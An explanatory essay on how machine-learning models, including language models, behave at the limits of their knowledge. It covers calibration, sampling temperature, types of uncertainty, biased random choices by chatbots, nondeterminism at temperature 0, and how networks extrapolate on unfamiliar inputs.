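# Whether a model's decisions become random at the limit of its knowledge, and what calibration and abstention can guarantee there

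## What it means for a model to reach the limit of its knowledge

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. It reaches the limit of its knowledge when it has to answer a case on which those examples give it little or no guidance. This often happens, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner, a user asks about somebody the internet hardly mentions, or an official wants help with a choice on which thoughtful people disagree. The model still produces an answer unless its makers have arranged otherwise. The answer depends on the probabilities that the model computes and on the rule that turns them into a single response, two things that are easily confused.

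### From an input to an answer

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes one that takes a three-dimensional scan of the retina and makes one of the four recommendations used at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only. It was wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients whose later records showed the right referral. The two best specialists in the comparison, working from the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%.

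The last step inside most such networks is simple. The network computes one number per option, a score (the technical word is logit), which can be anything, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of option $v$, and the sum runs over all the options. The results are positive and add up to 1 for any input. Given a scan of a thumb, a referral classifier of this kind still divides all the probability among the four referrals, because the formula has no term for "none of these".

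A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, does the same thing with text. Its options are tokens (words or pieces of words, some tens of thousands of them), and it computes a probability for each as the next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out, the basic training fits these numbers to a large body of text, and no term in the training objective refers to whether a sentence is true. High probability means "typical of such text". That often coincides with "correct", and sometimes doesn't. (Developers then put the model through further training, partly to reduce falsehoods.)

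A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. A language model can also state its confidence in words, which may differ from that probability. Neither guarantees that the answer is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show an image classifier that wrongly labelled one picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and another "stone wall" with 88%. Two errors are little evidence about the classifier's confidence in general, because some answers given with 83% confidence should be wrong. The relevant property is calibration, which means that confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large language models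 were close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the options were listed with letters.

Aboulalaâ stresses that the model supplies a whole probability distribution, and that choosing an answer from it is a separate decision. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option. Sampling draws an option at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as each option's probability. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but not always.

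Temperature is a setting that changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. At temperature $T$ the system divides every score by $T$ before applying softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is 1 again:

$$p_T(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$, the pieces keep their lengths. As $T$ falls towards 0, the largest piece grows to fill the line, and sampling approaches always picking the most probable option. As $T$ grows, the pieces approach equal length.

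Now take a question with four lettered options, on which a model computes probabilities of 0.28 for A and 0.24 each for B, C and D. (The scores behind this differ by only 0.15.) Arithmetic gives the share of each answer over many repetitions:

| Decision rule | A | B, C and D, each |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 0.1 | 61% | 13% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 31% | 23% |
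| Sampling, T = 1 | 28% | 24% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 26.5% | 24.5% |

The top four rows use the settings that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) compares in its experiments, from fully deterministic choice to the model's unmodified distribution. All five rows come from the same model with the same probabilities. Someone who saw only the answers would think the model had a firm view under deterministic choice and was choosing at random at $T=1$. Two runs at $T=1$ agree 25.1% of the time, compared with 25% for uniformly random choice among four options. Even at a temperature of 0.1, 39% of the answers are B, C or D, because A's lead is so small.

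The most-probable rule also hides how small that lead is, since a model that gave A a probability of 0.97 would answer A just as consistently. If the probabilities in the example are calibrated, A is wrong in 72% of such cases, so a model can give the same answer every time and still often be wrong.

Always choosing the most probable token works badly for long texts. Aboulalaâ describes the result as flat prose that falls into loops. Chatbots therefore usually sample from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%, which excludes the least probable tokens. On the four-option question this cutoff removes no options, since A and any two of the others reach only 76% together.

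### Three ways to run out of knowledge

**An unfamiliar input**, which engineers call out-of-distribution, is one unlike the training data. The eye classifier, for example, was first trained on scans from one manufacturer's machine. De Fauw and colleagues then collected scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine, which they chose partly because its images look so different. The images had changed, but the diseases and the knowledge of what to do about them were the same. Their system uses one network to map the scan into types of tissue and another to recommend a referral from that map. They had to retrain the first network for the new machine, and they report that referral accuracy then held up.

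A correct answer exists here, because the state of the patient's retina doesn't depend on which machine took the picture. The relation between the picture and the answer has changed. *Noise Injection* (Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term distribution shift for a systematic difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is tested or used on. In medicine, it lists imaging equipment among the causes, along with changes in the patients, in how common a disease is and in hospital routines. Such shifts do harm because networks learn whatever predicts the label in training, including marks that are specific to a hospital and unrelated to the disease. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested models that read tissue slides and found that nearly all of them represented slides in a way that grouped them by scanner rather than by specimen. *Cross-Dataset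 Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) cites an earlier result by Zech and colleagues, in which a pneumonia detector did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data.

More data can reveal the answer, but only if it is the right data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example. Inputs come in two types, 0 and 1, and every training example is of type 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. A hidden switch, set once to heads or tails, determines the label for type 1 and has no effect on type 0. A million more examples of type 0 would leave the uncertainty about the type 1 label at one full bit, while one labelled example of type 1 would remove it. Real scanners differ far less than these two types, since a retina looks at least somewhat similar on any of them, but more scans from the old machine may still do very little to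 reduce uncertainty on the new one.

**A missing fact** is different because the input can be ordinary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, was asked for the first author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Training text is full of birthdays, but the model lacks this particular one.

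Again a correct answer exists, and a single reliable document would reveal it. More examples of other people's birthdays would not, because no pattern links a name to a date. Such examples do teach a model what a birthday looks like, which is presumably why all three wrong answers are well-formed dates. The appropriate output was "I don't know", which the prompt allowed. Abstention means declining to answer or handing the case to somebody else. The idea is much older than language models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace classifiers with a "reject option" back to work from 1970.

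An **open dilemma** is a question on which informed people disagree and no answer is accepted as correct. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients. Ruth would gain 12 years of life from it and has waited 1 year. Omar would gain 8 years and has waited 5. These figures are exact. If a year of waiting counts for $w$ times as much as a year of life, Ruth's claim comes to $12 + w$ and Omar's to $8 + 5w$, and the two are equal at $w = 1$. Ruth should get the kidney if $w$ is below 1, and Omar should if it is above 1. Medical data can improve estimates of the years gained, and a survey could find which value of $w$ most people favour, but neither would show which value is right.

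A framework from decision theory makes the difference from the other two limits fairly exact. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) describes a decision in terms of the possible actions, an unknown state of the world, and a loss function that scores how bad each action is in each state. In the scan and birthday cases, knowledge of the state is missing, whereas in the kidney case one can know the state completely and still lack the loss function. Sometimes people can supply a loss function without much argument. De Fauw and colleagues had clinicians assign penalty points to the different diagnostic errors, then tuned their system to keep the penalties low. Ruth and Omar, however, disagree about what the penalties should be.

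Some philosophers would say that the dilemma still has a correct answer, though nobody has demonstrated it. Even if they are right, nobody can yet mark a model's choice as right or wrong. A confidence of 70% in "Ruth" therefore can't be compared with a frequency of correct answers, so calibration in its usual sense does not apply.

### Ignorance and chance

Researchers commonly sort uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, so more information can in principle remove it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world itself and remains however much information is gathered. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word *kichwa*. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give a 50% chance that the coin will land heads and a 50% chance that *kichwa* means "head" rather than "tail". They could look up the word in a dictionary,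 but they couldn't find out the result of the toss beforehand.

A single output probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability $\alpha$, and every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Averaging over these values gives a probability of heads of $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac12$. A coin known to be fair also gives ½, so a model that reports only this number does not distinguish complete ignorance about the coin from certainty that it is fair. Similarly, the 0.28 and 0.24 above might reflect a subject the model never learned, or one it learned thoroughly in which the outcomes really are that evenly spread.

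The unfamiliar scan and the missing birthday are mainly cases of ignorance, though some scans are too ambiguous for anybody to read. The kidney case doesn't fit either category very well, because the open question there is what to value.

The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is disputed, and much of the dispute is over what it means to "remove" uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an engineering paper, Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model. The label therefore depends on the modeller. Even the uncertainty in a coin toss is epistemic for someone who can measure the coin's full physical state as it leaves the hand. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) observe in *Position* that the vagueness of a question to a chatbot is irreducible if the chatbot must answer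 at once, but reducible if it may ask what the user meant.

Kirchhof and colleagues also show that respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two hypotheses, one under which the outcome is certain to be yes and one under which it is certain to be no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. Definitions also conflict in Young's two-type example, where the standard mathematical measure counts all the uncertainty about type 1 as epistemic. A popular definition counts none of it, because it includes only uncertainty that more training data would remove, and in this example more data removes none.

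In practice, it seems safer to ask what information would settle a case, and whether anyone could get it, than to argue over the label. That still leaves open whether a model's answers at each of these limits vary at random, depend on details that should not matter, or are wrong in the same way every time, and what calibration and abstention can guarantee there.

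## Four things "random" can mean

Someone who calls a model's answer random may mean that it would change if they asked again, that it depends on details that should not matter, that it is right no more often than a blind guess, or that nobody could have predicted it. All four are true of a student who answers an exam by rolling a die, which may be why people use one word for them. Models often fit one description but not the others, and each claim has its own test.

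Dispersion, the variation on repetition, is the easiest to check. A tester asks the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counts the answers. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, two runs agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

This is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1/4 for one that spreads its answers evenly over four options. A few runs are not enough, because an answer with a 5% probability has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 runs.

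Arbitrariness means that the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Testers check for it by changing only that thing, for example by shuffling the options or rewording the question. If the model samples, its answer might change even when the same prompt is repeated, so testers have to compare the share of each answer over many runs. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked models to flip 20 coins and varied whether the prompt named heads or tails first. At temperature 1.5, Qwen 2 began 47% of its sequences with heads when the prompt named heads first, and 91% when it named tails first. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 76% to 50%.

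Deciding whether a detail is irrelevant takes a judgement about the task, which is easy for a coin flip and harder for the tone in which a patient describes a symptom. The detail can also be one that no user sees, such as the random numbers used in training. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects this kind of arbitrariness with the legal notion of an arbitrary decision, which bears on due process.

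The claim that a model is right only as often as chance is about accuracy, so testing it requires an answer key and many questions. On 100 questions with four options each, blind guessing usually scores between 17 and 33. A model that scores 5 is not guessing blindly, since it must have learned something that steers it away from the right answers. The test can't be run on open dilemmas because they have no answer key.

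An observer can test predictability by fitting a rule to the model's past answers and trying it on new ones. Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained a simple statistical model to predict the eighth flip in a sequence from the seven before it. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best forecast for a fair coin is always 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. For sequences that people make up, the lowest known error is slightly above 0.24. Most of the language models were easier to predict than people, especially at low temperature. GPT-4 at temperature 0 often just alternated between heads and tails.

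Made-up cases show most clearly that a model can have some of these properties without others. Suppose a model is given four-option questions that it cannot answer, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. The second row of the table instead requires a question with two correct options.

| How the model answers | Varies on repetition? | Turns on irrelevant details? | How often right? | Predictable from past answers? |
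|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "B" | No | Yes | At chance | Yes |
| Samples evenly between two correct options | Yes | No | Always | Only that it will be one of the two |
| Repeats a popular misconception | No | No | Below chance | Yes |
| Turns the question's letters into a number by a fixed secret rule, and the number into an option | No | Yes | At chance | No |
| Draws evenly from all four options | Yes | No | At chance | No |

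The model that always answers "B" would look confident to anyone who only repeated the question. Shuffling the options reveals the pattern, because the model still picks "B" when a different answer is listed there. Programmers call the secret rule in the fourth row a hash function. It gives the same question the same answer every time, but an extra comma in the question can change that answer.

### Coin flips and random numbers

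Coin flips are a useful test because they have no correct answer and there is no reason to prefer either side. Van Koevering and Kleinberg also asked for single flips, using the prompts "Flip a coin" and "Flip a fair coin", at least 100 times per model and at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, answered heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. At 1.5, about 3% of its answers were tails.

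That 3% gives a rough idea of the probabilities underneath. If heads and tails are the only options, undoing the effect of the temperature means raising the odds to the power 1.5:

$$\left(\frac{0.03}{0.97}\right)^{1.5} \approx 0.005$$

So at temperature 1, Llama 3 would answer tails about once in 200 flips. The sampling works as designed, but the probabilities it draws from are very lopsided.

People are also biased when they make up coin flips. In earlier experiments that Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite, over 80% of people's sequences began with heads. Both people and the models switch between heads and tails too often. Eight flips of a fair coin contain 3.5 switches on average, while most of the models made around 5, even at higher temperatures. Llama 3 began 97% of its longer sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. It switched sides on 65% of flips when it wrote the results with spaces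 between them, but on only 38% without spaces. The models were apparently not reproducing memorized sequences. When they were given the opening of one of their own sequences, their continuations matched the original only about half the time, as expected by chance.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 could recognise samples that fitted a stated probability but could not reliably produce them. The model did well at judging whether sets of 100 zeros and ones, generated by an ordinary program, fitted the probability it was given. It was then asked to produce the zeros and ones itself, for 101 different probabilities. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the share of ones was off by 25 percentage points on average. With the best wording, which gave the probabilities of both a 0 and a 1, the error was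 still 12 points. Asking for longer reasoning first did not reliably help across models.

Having the model judge draws instead of making them did help. In verbalized rejection sampling, a method from Xiao and colleagues, the prompt contains a draw from a known distribution, such as a fair coin, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the target is 80% ones, the model should accept every 1 and a quarter of the zeros, which leaves four ones for each zero. Averaged over four wordings, this cut the error from about 20 points to 6. But part of the randomness now comes from outside the model, and letting the model call a random-number generator where it can seems simpler.

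Newer models have not outgrown the problem. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models from 2025 and 2026 a benchmark of 200 random choices. They asked for each choice 50 times at temperature 1, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. For the coin toss, the table gives the share of answers that went to whichever side the model favoured:

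| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

(The paper's text reports Claude Sonnet 4.6's 100% result for Chinese, not English.) In 50 flips of a fair coin, there is about a 97% chance that neither side comes up more than 32 times, or 64%. Only 7 of the 28 results fall within that range. Five of the seven models look like a fair coin in at least one language, but none does in all four. The language of the request is irrelevant to a coin toss, so these results show arbitrariness as well as a lack of dispersion.

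The results for whole numbers from −10 to 10 were similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number all 50 times, in English and in Chinese. Kimi K2.5 gave different numbers in English but always the same one in Chinese. Most models favoured 3 and 7, positive or negative.

On four-digit PINs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 again mostly repeated itself, but Zheng and colleagues report near-perfect uniformity for most of the other models. Fifty draws are too few to support that conclusion. They could at most show that a model rarely repeats a PIN, which it could do while using only a small part of the range. Their index divides the entropy of the answers (a measure of spread) by its maximum for 10,000 PINs, so with 50 draws it cannot exceed $\ln 50 / \ln 10{,}000 \approx 0.42$, even if no PIN repeats. They report values above 0.87, so they must have calculated these some other way.

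Replacing the option letters with shapes, Greek letters or meaningless tags mostly gave the models new favourites instead of making their choices even. It can be hard to tell what a favourite depends on. One item on the benchmark has four roses in a row, identical except that the third is very slightly blurred, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the third in 44 of 50 English trials. It might have been responding to the blur or habitually picking the third position, and one would have to move the blur to find out.

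I think the general lesson is that a model can have no reason to prefer one option over another and still give them different probabilities. Softmax gives heads and tails equal probabilities only if their scores are equal. Training on text doesn't make two scores equal just because the task treats the options alike.

### Why answers can vary at temperature 0

In the coin-flip tests, GPT-4 answered heads 65% of the time at temperature 0, even though the system should take the most probable token at that setting and so give the same side every time. Van Koevering and Kleinberg note that the servers behind a commercial model may add variation, and later work on open models has shown how this can happen.

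Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of additions can affect a sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up those sums. An identical batch gives identical scores every time, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can't see or control.

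The effect on the scores is usually tiny, so it matters only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model through 32,640 next-token decisions, first unbatched and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 decisions, all among the 1,405 where the two best scores differed by less than 0.05. Repeating the unbatched run changed none.

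How close a tie has to be for the choice to change depends on the number format. Those figures are for a 16-bit format. With bfloat16, another common 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, the disturbances were eight times as large, and about one in a thousand reached 0.375. In the four-option question from the previous section, A led by 0.15, so the choice would be safe in the first format but at some risk in bfloat16. With 32-bit numbers, no tokens changed.

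Larger batches do not necessarily change a model's output more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose output changed from the 58th token on in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. One prompt doesn't show how often this happens.

A single changed token can change all the text after it. Thinking Machines prompted a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman", the physicist, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so the model's outputs were dispersed here without being wrong. After Thinking Machines replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, taking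 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test.

Sometimes the change affects whether the answer is right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. At temperature 0 and in bfloat16, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9 percentage points. In one of their examples, two runs diverge at a point where one gives "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gives "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

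Variation at temperature 0 is therefore evidence of a near-tie between next tokens, but it is weak evidence of ignorance, because the tie may be between two ways of wording something the model has learned well.

### Whether a deterministic program can be random

A program that starts from exactly the same state does exactly the same thing, so one might object that no model's answer is ever random. This applies even to sampling. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the "random" numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value, the seed. They describe the same step in two ways, which in simplified notation are

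$$Y \sim D(P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = D(P, R)$$

Here $Y$ is the output, $P$ the model's probabilities, $D$ the decoding rule and $R$ the state of the random number generator. The output is a draw from a distribution when $R$ is not fixed, but a deterministic function of the inputs when $R$, the hardware and the software are all fixed.

The objection is right that every answer has a cause, but all four claims are compatible with that. Dispersion is measured across runs that share a question but not necessarily a seed. Arbitrariness requires a cause, but one that should not have mattered. Accuracy at chance describes how the answers relate to the truth, regardless of how the program produced them. Predictability, as with a tossed coin, depends on what the observer knows. Someone with the seed could predict every draw, but a user without it could not.

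I think the objection is right that "the model is random" is incomplete until the speaker says what stays fixed. Thinking Machines' model was dispersed when only the question was fixed, but not when the order of additions was fixed too.

### Picking without a reason

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can choose an option without a reason to prefer it. In the best-known story, Buridan's ass, a hungry ass stands midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The story is named after the 14th-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although it does not appear in his surviving works. Aristotle had already mentioned a man, equally hungry and thirsty, who stays put between food and drink.

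Programs don't get stuck like the ass. Hydari and Iqbal note that if two tokens tie exactly, greedy decoding typically takes the one with the lower number in the model's list of tokens. Sampling at a temperature just above 0 would instead choose between them at random, with equal probability.

People don't get stuck either. "Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of selecting. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises it in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they decide based on reasons, and pick when they are indifferent between the options and take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit's example is a bowl of identical candies from which you may take only one, when you would rather have one than none. The story of the ass overlooks that last condition. The ass has an excellent reason to eat from one of the piles, even though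 it has no reason to prefer the left one.

The distinction applies only loosely to language models, because it is debatable whether they have preferences. We can still ask whether a task gives any reason to prefer one answer over another. Llama 3 gave heads a much higher score than tails, which explains its answers but is not a reason to call heads. In that sense the model was picking, even though it strongly favored heads.

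This is often not a defect. Sunstein points out that picking is easier than choosing, and that it sometimes makes sense even for government officials. A shopper who looked for a reason to take one of two identical soup cans would waste time. A model that must call Feynman's birthplace either "Queens" or "New York City" loses nothing by picking, even if it picks "Queens" 99% of the time.

Lopsided picking does matter when people are owed an equal chance. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from selection by a formal lottery, such as a coin toss. A fair lottery gives each option the same chance, while picking only ensures that something gets taken. If a hospital used a model to break ties between patients with exactly equal claims, and the model always named whoever came first alphabetically, each decision would look harmless, but over the years people whose names begin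 with W would lose nearly every tie. The hospital should use a random-number generator instead.

Picking is also a mistake when the options look equal only because the model lacks knowledge. The researcher whose birthday DeepSeek-V3 got wrong has one birthday, however evenly the model spreads its probabilities. The candy example's condition that any choice is better than none also fails here, because a wrong date is worse than no date.

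Open dilemmas are harder to classify. Suppose somebody can't decide whether Ruth or Omar should get the kidney. If they were indifferent, a small improvement on one side, such as an extra month of life for Ruth, would settle it. But most people who are torn would still be torn after hearing about the extra month, because they haven't worked out how much waiting should count. They aren't picking in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, because that requires indifference. A model that answers "Ruth" half the time and "Omar" the other half might be in either position, and we couldn't tell which from those answers alone. Asking again with the extra month added would give some evidence.

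## What a network does with unfamiliar inputs

The referral classifier from the first section would give an answer even for a scan of a thumb. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence against what it describes as the prevailing belief, that such answers are both erratic and overconfident. Researchers had good reasons for that belief, though. They had made images that look like nothing in particular to a person but that classifiers label with great confidence. There is also a proof that a very common kind of network becomes almost certain about inputs far enough from its training data, in almost any direction.

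### Continuing in a straight line

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the proof, which applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at 0. Combining many ReLUs with weighted sums gives a function made of flat pieces, like the facets of a cut gemstone. The number of pieces is finite, though it may be enormous.

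Now take an input $x$, such as an image written as a list of brightness values, and multiply every value by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Each flat piece covers a convex region, so a straight line that leaves a region can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of each class $k$ changes at a constant rate:

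$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the lead of the class with the largest slope $s_k$ over every other class grows without limit. With two classes, softmax turns a lead of $d$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If the lead is $0.5\alpha$, the probability is 62% at $\alpha = 1$, 88% at $\alpha = 4$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$, although the input has not become any more typical of the winning class. The proof requires the classes to have different slopes, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a trained network. Raising the softmax temperature only delays the rise in confidence, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers accepts these answers.

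Hein and colleagues tried this on images of random noise, scaling each one up until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and it was 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Brightness has a maximum, so the scaled inputs are no longer valid images, and the theorem doesn't directly cover images. But when the researchers cut the scaled values back to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the inputs.

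Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues also prove that an older design, in which each unit responds only to inputs near a stored training example, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from the data.

When a network predicts a number instead of a class, the straight line appears directly in its output. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to the predictions of ReLU networks outside the training range, and the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They proved that this happens for an idealised network with two layers and unlimited width, and found the same behaviour in ordinary networks of various depths.

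Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the rule $y = x^2$, using values of $x$ between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at $x = 3$, so a ReLU network that has learned it well continues roughly along the line $6x - 9$. That gives 27 instead of 36 at $x = 6$, and 171 instead of 900 at $x = 30$. Replacing the ReLU with GELU, a smoother function common in language models, did not help at large $x$. At $x = 200$, that network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

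These errors are large but hardly random, since anyone who knows the slope at the edge of the training data can predict them. The straight line is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network recovers a linear rule everywhere if the training data extend in every direction. Real data often fail this condition because they lack some combinations of features, as when every camel in an image collection stands in a desert.

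The training data can determine the answer to a question even when it is far from the training examples. Rocha and colleagues report that, on an artificial wave pattern, someone who had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data alone. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those questions, while methods that measure distance from the training data rated them as the most uncertain.

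### Falling back on a default

The measurements by Hein and colleagues suggest a different pattern. The table gives the average confidence of two ordinary networks, each choosing among ten classes.

| Images shown | Trained on digits | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the familiar kind | 99% | 95% |
| Unfamiliar images | 65% (clothing) | 80% (house numbers) |
| Random noise | 46% | 83% |
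| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 100% |

None of the ten classes fits a picture of a shirt, and an even split would give each class 10%, so 65% confidence is far too high, though it is well below 99%. Confidence fell on the unaltered unfamiliar images, whereas one would expect it to rise if unfamiliarity alone made networks more certain.

Kang and colleagues propose that such outputs are drifting towards a particular place, which they call the optimal constant solution. This is the best output a network could give if it had to ignore the input altogether:

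$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct labels in the training data, and $L$ is the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. The inputs do not appear in the formula.

Suppose a network learns to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones, and 70% of its training images are benign. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the network always gives "benign" a probability of $p$, its average loss is

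$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.7$. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 1.39 for a network that always puts 99% on "benign". A classifier's default answer is therefore the mix of labels in its training data. A network that predicts a number and trains on squared error defaults to the average of the training labels.

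Given this default, a system that picks the most probable answer always outputs "benign", while one that samples outputs "benign" 70% of the time. If 70% of the unfamiliar lesions are benign, the network's 70% confidence is calibrated, although it contains no information about any particular patient.

To test the idea, Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, faces, skin images and Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on altered or different data, such as sketches of objects that had appeared only in photographs during training. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a second, simpler model to tell it apart from the original data. On average, the easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs came to the default. This held for two main types of network and three loss functions.

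Some of the networks predicted a number together with a margin of error, and the margin grew on unfamiliar inputs. This growth is expected if the network is approaching a default based on the whole range of training labels, but not if unfamiliar inputs simply make all outputs smaller. In a classifier, the two effects would look much the same.

The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker than the rest. Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would move the average towards the default.

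### Why the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers, its internal representation of the input, by a table of weights, then adds constants called biases, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues found that the representations of training inputs occupy relatively few directions, and that the weights mostly respond to those directions. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside them, so the multiplication in each layer shrinks it, until the output comes mostly from the biases.

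Invented numbers for the skin classifier illustrate the effect. Suppose the biases alone give "benign" a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. A clearly malignant lesion photographed with the usual camera shifts the lead by −5, and the probability of "benign" falls to 1.5%. If an unfamiliar camera weakens that shift to −0.5, the lead stays positive at 0.35, so the network gives "benign" a probability of 59% and misclassifies the same lesion.

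The biases might not have matched the default, so Kang and colleagues checked this separately. When they replaced the representation in a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They also prove that, in a simplified network with a single bias, the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary determine the sign and relative size of that bias. It will approximate the default if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, which seems plausible but isn't guaranteed.

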